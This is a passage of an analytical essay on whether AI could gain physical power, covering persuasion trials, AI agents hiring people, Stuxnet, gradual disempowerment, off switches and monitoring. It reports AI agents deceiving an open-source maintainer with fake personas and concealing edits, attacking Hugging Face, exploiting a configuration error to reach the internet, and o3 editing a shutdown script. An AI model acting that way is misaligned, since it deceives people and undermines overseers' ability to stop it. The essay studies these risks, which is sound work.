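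On this reading, the comparison with apes is our only example of a species crossing a threshold. It doesn't imply that a second threshold exists above the human level, where a little more brainpower would again transform what a creature can do. Grace also doubts that AI researchers would happen to find a comparable improvement just as their systems reached human level.

### Power from culture

Grace writes that human-level intelligence by itself gets "nearly nothing. A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She illustrates how much people owe to what others have learned by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Bob relies on knowledge that other people worked out and passed on, and on banks and communication networks that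 let millions of strangers cooperate.

Something close to this thought experiment happened in 1861, when the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, and died where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They ate nardoo, a local fern, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently without the preparation that made it safe to live on. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Cegłowski similarly says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could start building microchips again.

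This is a good argument against the idea that a program slightly cleverer than a person would quickly out-invent the rest of the world. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, worked on it. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might have saved the project a good deal of effort, but it could not have replaced the other hundred thousand people.

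Grace adds that a clever person in a modern economy mostly buys more of the same technology that everyone else can buy. She cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The extra income is worthwhile, but it doesn't let them dominate others. These figures compare people who live under the same laws and think at similar speeds, so they are weak evidence about an AI system that differs from people much more than people differ from one another.

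Unlike Alice, a language model is also trained on more of the world's recorded knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, the view that human power comes from culture gives little reassurance. It implies that we should worry less about a lone artificial genius and more about large numbers of systems that share information, and a big developer can already run more copies of a model than the Manhattan Project had staff.

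Some of the knowledge people inherit isn't in any text. Engineers at a chip factory know things they have never written down, and their machines were shaped by decades of other people's decisions. Whoever owns the factory can use all that knowledge without understanding it, whereas someone who has only read about the factory cannot. An AI system could acquire such knowledge by working in factories, as people do, but someone would have to give it access.

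Permission matters outside factories too. Bob can order furniture partly because a bank will hold his money and a court will enforce his contracts. Grace points out that AI systems may have no property, vote or wages, so the proceeds of their work would go to their owners. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, some people worried about a program that made trillions on the stock market. One commenter replied that the world would sooner shut the markets permanently, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, than let one trader become that dominant. A fortune gives power only while other people honour it, although they might not act in time.

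Grace also applies the argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match everyone else's, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet few people think that corporations will end the world. She allows that there may be good reasons for this, such as that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. But she argues that anyone making the case for AI risk must then state those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

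Corporations have sometimes gained enormous power. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a London trading firm, ruled much of India and had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian. It could borrow large sums and pay its troops regularly, so its officers did not need to be cleverer than the rulers they defeated. But the company depended on those troops, and many of them mutinied in 1857. A company staffed by AI copies might not face that check on its power, so the history of corporations may understate what such a company could do.

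### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point about tools and knowledge into a general view of AI. They say that people are powerful because of their technology, which has changed enormously, rather than their biology, which has hardly changed. In their opinion, the idea of superintelligence conflates capability with power and becomes incoherent once we separate the two. AI is also one of the tools that make people more powerful. Grace likewise observes that an AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators to help.

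Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this process into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals start using the products, and eventually people change how they live and work to suit the technology. A high score on a test belongs to the first stage. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day."

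Their view could hold even if models keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it strange that so many people had warmed to their essay after finding GPT-5 disappointing. The essay is about what societies do with AI, so the quality of any one model is little evidence for or against it.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) takes the other side. It accepts that test scores can mislead, that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are nearer the truth about jobs. But it challenges their predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence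 has since moved against the prediction about persuasion, though most of the experiments have not asked people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power, and the distinction explains why a model can score very well on a test and have no effect on the world. It also suggests monitoring what AI systems have access to. But their timetable applies best where an organisation such as a hospital or a bank has to decide to adopt a system. Hugging Face never decided to adopt the agents that attacked it. Owners may also give systems access for ordinary commercial reasons, as the manager of the conference centre did when she gave her agent a payment card, long before anyone has established whether the system can be trusted with it.

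### Bottlenecks

Even a system with plenty of knowledge and access has to wait for things to happen. Davis wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI answered that saving time is what makes a fast machine dangerous. It imagined a group of AI scientists whose only advantage was thinking a million times as fast as people. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 250,000 years in three months.

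These figures assume that progress consists of thinking. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of a research project, just as it limits how much an analyst gains from a fast machine if she still has to make the decisions. The speed-up is again 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is now the share of the project's time spent thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, is spent on tasks such as growing cells, pouring concrete and waiting for replies. As s increases, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

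| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time | Length of a ten-year project if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 | about 5 weeks |

If thinking takes up 30 per cent of a project, making the thinking a million times as fast shortens the project only slightly more than making it ten times as fast. MIRI concedes the general point in a note. It says that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build one might hold an AI back more than its thinking speed, and people would find the AI's progress easier to monitor.

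Vaccines are a good example of a low p. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, so a machine that could have designed it instantly would have saved about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after Moderna had tested it on tens of thousands of people and learned to make it in bulk.

However, p can change. Calculation can sometimes replace an experiment. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, but DeepMind's AlphaFold program can now predict many of these shapes in minutes. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and robots can run more of them at once. The simple formula doesn't account for these ways of shortening the slow part of a project.

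People can also change p by changing the rules. Requiring a person to approve each important step adds waiting time, however fast the machine is, but someone who ignores the rules avoids that wait. Moderna spent most of its eleven months making sure that the vaccine worked and was safe, whereas the maker of a weapon doesn't need to run safety trials. An attacker can also choose a project that is nearly all thinking. Breaking into a computer system involves far less waiting than building a factory, so an AI that thinks quickly will gain power sooner through software than through industry.

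*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction for AI that improves AI, between how fast the models get better and how fast the rest of the world changes as a result. The second depends on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks, and the author suspects that better capabilities will remove these less easily than people often assume. Even improving the models takes more than thought, because researchers have to wait for chips and for training runs that can last months.

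Some tasks also have little room for improvement, or "headroom" as Grace calls it, however good the thinking. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, forks can hardly be improved, and the weather is so chaotic that AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can. She thinks many important tasks have a lot of headroom, but that nobody has established how much. In a contest, even a modest advantage can matter, because the aim is to be better than the opponent. If two countries start the same ten-year weapons programme on the same day and one works 1.4 times as fast, it will have the weapon about three years before the other.

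### Two tests on people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to language models, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed the whole sequence of core tasks.

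Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

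That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. Very few people in either group finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main measure. But it is evidence against the idea that a chatbot that answers biology questions well would turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. Keeping cells alive and handling tiny amounts of liquid take practice, and reading better instructions is only a small part of the job.

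The other test is about software, where we might expect far less waiting. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law offers one way to interpret these numbers. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, then p was about 0.36, meaning that coding made up a little over a third of the work of a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing what goes wrong. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. This is an illustration more than an estimate, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and because producing more code is not the same as doing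 the same work faster. Downloads also depend on how much time people have to try new software.

We can't infer much about stronger systems from either result. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the time horizons that METR measured for leading models roughly tripled over about the next six months. A stronger model might coach a novice through a failed experiment, or the novice's lack of practical skill might limit it in the same way. The trial also did not test what a trained virologist could do with the same help. In software, an agent that reviewed, tested and released its own code would speed up the steps that now slow programmers down, so p would rise. Downloads measure whether people want a program, which matters a great deal to a software company but not to someone writing a virus that installs itself.

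## How can software without a body affect the physical world?

A virus that installs itself on a million computers has still acted only on computers. Some sceptics think software can't affect anything else, because acting on the physical world takes a body.

Which premise fails depends on what counts as a body. Software can't lift a brick, but it can send a message to a bricklayer or a signal to a crane. If the body in the second premise has to be the software's own, that premise is false, because software can act through the bricklayer or the crane. If people's bodies and machines count as well, the third premise is false, because software can already use many of both. That leaves the practical question of how much software can get people and machines to do.

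### The comparison with dictators

*No Physical Substrate, No Problem* is Scott Alexander's 2015 reply to the objection that an AI has no body. A common reply compares an AI with a dictator. *Memetic Judo #2*, a LessWrong post, credits Karl von Wendt with a short form of it: if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator, who can't invade another country on his own. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses the example of Hitler, who took over a continent through his skill at oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices. It also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire without ever showing his face.

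The comparison with Hitler refutes the claim that doing great harm requires a body of one's own, since his physical strength wasn't why people obeyed him. But it doesn't show that an AI could acquire followers. A dictator's subordinates obey him for pay, out of fear or out of loyalty, and an AI would have to give people such motives itself.

The easiest way for an AI to get people to act for it would be to pay them, because money moves electronically, though the AI would first have to get some. Ruling by fear would be much harder. A dictator's threats are credible because other subordinates will carry them out, so each person obeys partly because he expects everyone else to. If that expectation disappears, the dictator can lose power within days. On 21 December 1989, a crowd in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech. The army changed sides the next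 day, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. An AI that had just started to give orders would be in a weaker position than Ceaușescu in his last days, because nobody would expect anyone else to obey it.

People become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. This is only weak evidence of the kind of loyalty a dictator has, because the users wanted a product they liked and were not taking orders from it, but it suggests that people can take the side of an AI that has no face.

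Most dictators also start with an organisation. Hitler spent more than a decade building up a party, and when he became chancellor in 1933 he took over a police force and a civil service that were used to following instructions. Alexander calls Hitler a lower bound on how bad a superintelligent persuader could be, because a superintelligence should do at least as well as people with far less skill. However, Hitler's success also depended on the Depression and on politicians who thought they could control him, and many gifted speakers have never gained power. Nakamoto is a doubtful lower bound too. He wrote the software as well as the forum post, worked with other programmers for about two years, and has left nearly all of his coins untouched, so nobody knows how much power they would buy. Both men are better seen as examples of what someone can achieve with words in the right circumstances.

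### Persuading people

The best measurements of this route come from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

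| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who came back for coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

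The researchers gave the humans a good chance of winning. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap was narrower after the coaching, but the improvement was small enough to be chance.

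The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 37 without them. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

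The AI in these experiments seems to have won by producing more arguments per minute. If so, persuasion is another case in which fast hardware gives a machine an advantage over people who could do the same thing slowly. The AI did not need to understand the hopes and fears of everyone it talked to, as the hypothetical machine in the *Superintelligence FAQ* does.

People can change their opinions without changing what they do, so the fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by about 21 pence. However, participants could give away at most £1, to a cause that few people object to, and none of the experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to do something dangerous.

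Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A dictator whose followers lost conviction this quickly would not stay in power for long. An AI could keep talking to the same person every day, but no one has tested whether that would make the effect last. Even so, a moment's agreement is enough for some harmful acts, such as when a caretaker is persuaded to let a stranger into a building.

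The participants had also signed up for a paid survey, so they stayed to read long messages from a stranger. Elsewhere people delete such messages, and many platforms check who is sending them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

### Paying people

An AI that can pay people to do things doesn't need to be persuasive. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model got a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test showed that it could produce a convincing lie, but not that it could manage workers.

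In early 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can browse people's profiles, offer them tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. One of the first offers was $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a gimmick. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site soon claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents.

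AI agents have since done some real hiring. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* cites a count of more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This is a small but complete example of software affecting the physical world by hiring a person.

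Such cases appear to be rare. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that somebody is willing to work. The site also invites people to post tasks, so the number of tasks advertised doesn't show how many came from AI. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reported that some jobs had attracted several applicants but had not been completed, and that people still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (El País, October 2026) still described the platform's success as symbolic.

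Semafor connects the site with a long-standing warning that AI agents could pose an existential threat by paying people to work for them, and hopes that none of the advertised jobs is anything like "synthesize viral DNA". A worker has no reason to care who ordered a beer delivery, but could refuse an obviously criminal request or call the police. This protection is weaker if the worker doesn't understand what the job is for. In 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face. They said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. But the men who recruited them also had to obtain the nerve agent, which is far harder than finding someone for an odd job.

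An AI that hires people is also limited by their skill. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to language models made no clear difference to how many finished the whole sequence of tasks. An untrained person hired for an afternoon would probably do no better. An AI could look for a trained biologist instead, but a biologist is much more likely to recognise a dangerous request.

### Machines on a network

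Software can also act through machines without involving anyone nearby. Replying to Michael Shermer in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) wrote that the "fingers or tentacles" of a superintelligence would be any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites and nuclear warning systems. Torres is right that a machine doesn't need a humanoid body if it can use other devices. But whether a device is within reach has to be settled case by case, and Torres's list includes both equipment in ordinary laboratories and some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

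Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that software can break physical machines. It had spread to computers at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. Stuxnet changed their speed until centrifuges failed, while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

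According to many press reports, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, though neither government has admitted it. They reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the type used at Natanz, and somebody had to carry it into the plant because the control systems there were not connected to the internet. The attackers therefore needed detailed knowledge of one plant, expensive equipment to practise on and human help, as well as good programmers. An AI might do the programming much faster, but it would still need the rest. Iran also recovered and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Stuxnet shows that software can do physical damage, but it is weak evidence of how easily an AI could do so by itself.

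*Stuxnet, not Skynet* goes further, arguing from the damage Stuxnet did in secret that a superhuman AI could plausibly break into rival developers' computers and make their models loyal to itself. In the same scenario, the AI later shows human experts false information about what is happening, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. But Stuxnet deceived only the staff of one plant about one kind of machine. To deceive every expert in the world about everything that matters, an AI would have to keep thousands of independent sources of information consistent, including people who can check in person.

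### Test runs on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve security challenges on simulated computer networks. It had given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected, or were meant to affect, real people and organisations.

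The most serious case involved an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code, then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to get other people to run files it sent them. One recipient became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

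Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve its challenge, and getting a stranger to accept the code looked like a way to do that. Like the dictator in the comparison, it could get another person to do what it couldn't do directly, and it worked this out on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same month relied less on deceiving people but got further, because they broke into a company's systems.

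Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 has a one in five chance of taking such actions in a given run.

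The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes acted the same way when it had all it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's technical report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. That matters for judging how the model might behave outside a test, but the maintainer was under the same pressure either way.

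People in positions like the maintainer's may be much harder to persuade than the averages in the persuasion experiments suggest. Participants in those experiments were unfamiliar with the subject, had little to lose and received arguments faster than they could check them. A maintainer expects bad proposals, can take a week to reply and can refuse without giving a reason. AISI is less reassured by the maintainer's refusal, and notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

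### Access that people grant

An AI doesn't need to deceive anyone or break into anything if its owners give it access to make it more useful. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a superintelligence kept in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. It calls this arrangement possibly safe but "definitely useless". But if the experts ask for a cure for cancer and get one, people will manufacture the chemical and inject it into millions of patients, and the machine will have affected the physical world through a pharmaceutical factory.

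The example is slightly unfair to the experts, who could first test the drug on a few volunteers. That would expose most poisons, though perhaps not one that took ten years to take effect. Some answers are also much easier to check than others. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but we may have to try an economic policy to find out whether it works.

Even ordinary software with no intelligence can do great harm when people give it access to physical equipment. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners because faulty sensor readings indicated that they were climbing too steeply. The program could do this without a body of its own because Boeing had given it control of part of the tail. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

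Software that people trust can be just as dangerous as software that controls a machine. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people connected with running local post offices, many of them of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on an accounting program called Horizon. Horizon could only display numbers, and the shortfalls it showed often did not exist, but the Post Office and the courts believed its figures. Some of the accused went to prison, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 to overturn the convictions.

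Owners now grant similar access to AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with a budget and an email account. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, and asked people from a partner company, Andon Labs, to fill the shelves. They stocked the fridge with drinks, so Claude didn't need hands to run the shop, but it showed poor judgment. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, lost money overall, and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Later models are considerably better at long tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how today's agents would manage a shop.

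Chemists have also connected language models to laboratory equipment. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions from a request in plain English and operated the machines that mixed the ingredients. People still had to carry the samples from one machine to the next. The reactions were well known and harmless, and the chemists had chosen the goal. The experiment shows that a language model can control laboratory equipment, but not that it could use the equipment to make something dangerous without anyone in the laboratory noticing.

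### Losing control without an attack

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future simply by continuing to grant access. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
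2. As AI gets better and cheaper, institutions that rely on it will outcompete those that rely on people.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve their interests.
4. People will also lose the means to reverse the change, since strikes, taxes and votes have force only while institutions depend on them or choose to respect them.
5. Therefore people could lose control permanently, even if no AI system ever attacked them or planned to.

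Oil states are a partial precedent for the third step. A government that can fund its army with oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many political scientists think this helps explain why several such governments have been able to ignore their citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a society can keep control if it sets up the right rules in time.

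*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a similar stage, in which AI-controlled robots take over more and more of the economy and many people approve because the results are profitable. One commenter on the essay observed that people would be happy to cooperate at this stage. Another drew a less alarming conclusion from the scenario as a whole. The AI does its damage with robot factories, armed drones and laboratories that make viruses, and the commenter argued that if people kept control of such equipment, the story could never reach its end, however intelligent the AI was.

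That is good advice about weapons and laboratories, but it helps less against gradual disempowerment. The access that matters there is spread across millions of ordinary decisions about who approves a loan, hires an employee or drafts a law, and no single decision looks dangerous enough to regulate.

A more serious objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can tell them to stop, and voters can use their own AI advisers to notice that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people may control each system without controlling the overall result. Every driver in a traffic jam fully controls a car, and none of them wants the jam. Similarly, companies might keep their AI managers even if every company regretted the outcome, because any company that went back to human managers would fall behind competitors that did not.

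This reply shows that the process could continue against most people's wishes, but not that it would be impossible to stop. Governments have often dealt with such problems, for instance by banning child labour, which individual factory owners could not afford to give up alone. The argument also assumes that AI will become able to do nearly everything institutions now need people for, and that governments won't act while they still depend on voters. The first three steps are plausible if AI becomes that capable. The fourth is the weakest because it relies on a forecast about politics over several decades.

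### Local and catastrophic harm

Software has caused local harm in documented cases, and the claim that it could cause catastrophic harm is an inference from them. Similarly, a kitchen fire shows that houses can burn, but whether the fire spreads through a city depends on how close together the houses are and how soon the fire brigade arrives.

People usually stop software from doing more damage once they find out what is wrong. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. But sometimes the damage happens faster than people can respond. In 2012, a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. The losses were limited to what one firm could trade, and nobody died. This kind of failure would cause a catastrophe only if software did damage about as quickly in a system on which millions of lives depended.

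Torres's list includes the nearest thing to a historical example. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Its satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors so. If he had passed it on as genuine, they might still have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war. But the incident shows that a false message could contribute to a catastrophe if its recipients had weapons and very little time to respond.

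AISI says AI agents in its test acted without permission between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had stopped every run. To do serious harm, an agent would have to survive much longer against people trying to stop it, or do something they could not undo. No known agent has done either.

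## Do people keep control because they hold the hardware?

AISI could stop the agents in its test within an hour because they were running on its own computers. The best physical argument against an AI catastrophe is that every algorithm runs on a machine, and people own, power and repair the machines. People can therefore switch a dangerous system off, and an AI that got rid of people would have nobody left to keep it running.

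### The off switch

In his 1951 radio talk, Turing raised the possibility of keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell quotes the remark but doesn't believe the method would work, and he thinks Turing had little faith in it either. He compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The machine, he writes, would already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. It would do so even without a wish to stay alive, because once switched off it could not achieve whatever objective people had given it.

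Under Russell's argument, a capable machine has a reason to resist, but not necessarily a way to. Two Go players start with an empty board and the same choice of moves, whereas people start with control of all the machine's switches, the buildings that house it and the keys to them. Even at Go, a very strong program can have a blind spot. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found using another program.

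There is some evidence that AI systems act on the reason Russell describes. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer before it had finished. In many runs o3 altered the script so that it could carry on. It still sometimes did this when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, though much less often. However, Palisade had put the script where o3 could edit it, and a switch on the wall would still have turned the computer off.

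### Checkpoints

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combine his remark with similar ones into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. It runs roughly as follows:

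1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, the world would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. For example, people would have to build the AI, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying them.

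Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives offer little protection. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so they expect it to earn money on financial markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, and store copies of itself in many places. They have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds it. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer was "don't build one". But following that advice would require people to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and competing companies and countries to all hold back.

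The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because people who have an opportunity to intervene may not take it. On the other hand, Swoboda and colleagues too readily assume that a highly intelligent machine would succeed. A machine could plan better than any general and still fail to get into a missile silo whose controls have no connection to the outside. Swoboda and colleagues also say little about systems that are dangerous but well short of superintelligent. These would probably come first, and an off switch would be most useful against them.

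### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped some of their AI work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused any work on its research computers in which its most advanced models could run code. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also stopped some of its training for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold, though smaller ones continued. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

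OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

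Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about pauses because no leading company joined the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in an open letter in 2023. They argued that if companies would not stop then, there was no good reason to expect them to act responsibly when more was at stake. The pauses of 2026 count against this, since companies did stop, at some expense. But the letter had asked everyone to stop for six months before anything had gone wrong, whereas in 2026 each company stopped only part of its own work, for days or weeks, after trouble with its own systems.

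The pauses are also better evidence of whether companies are willing to stop than of whether they could stop a system that resisted. And nobody can switch off a system for misbehaving until someone notices. AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing, and OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI was slow partly because it had not been monitoring everything. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. OpenAI's new monitors inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

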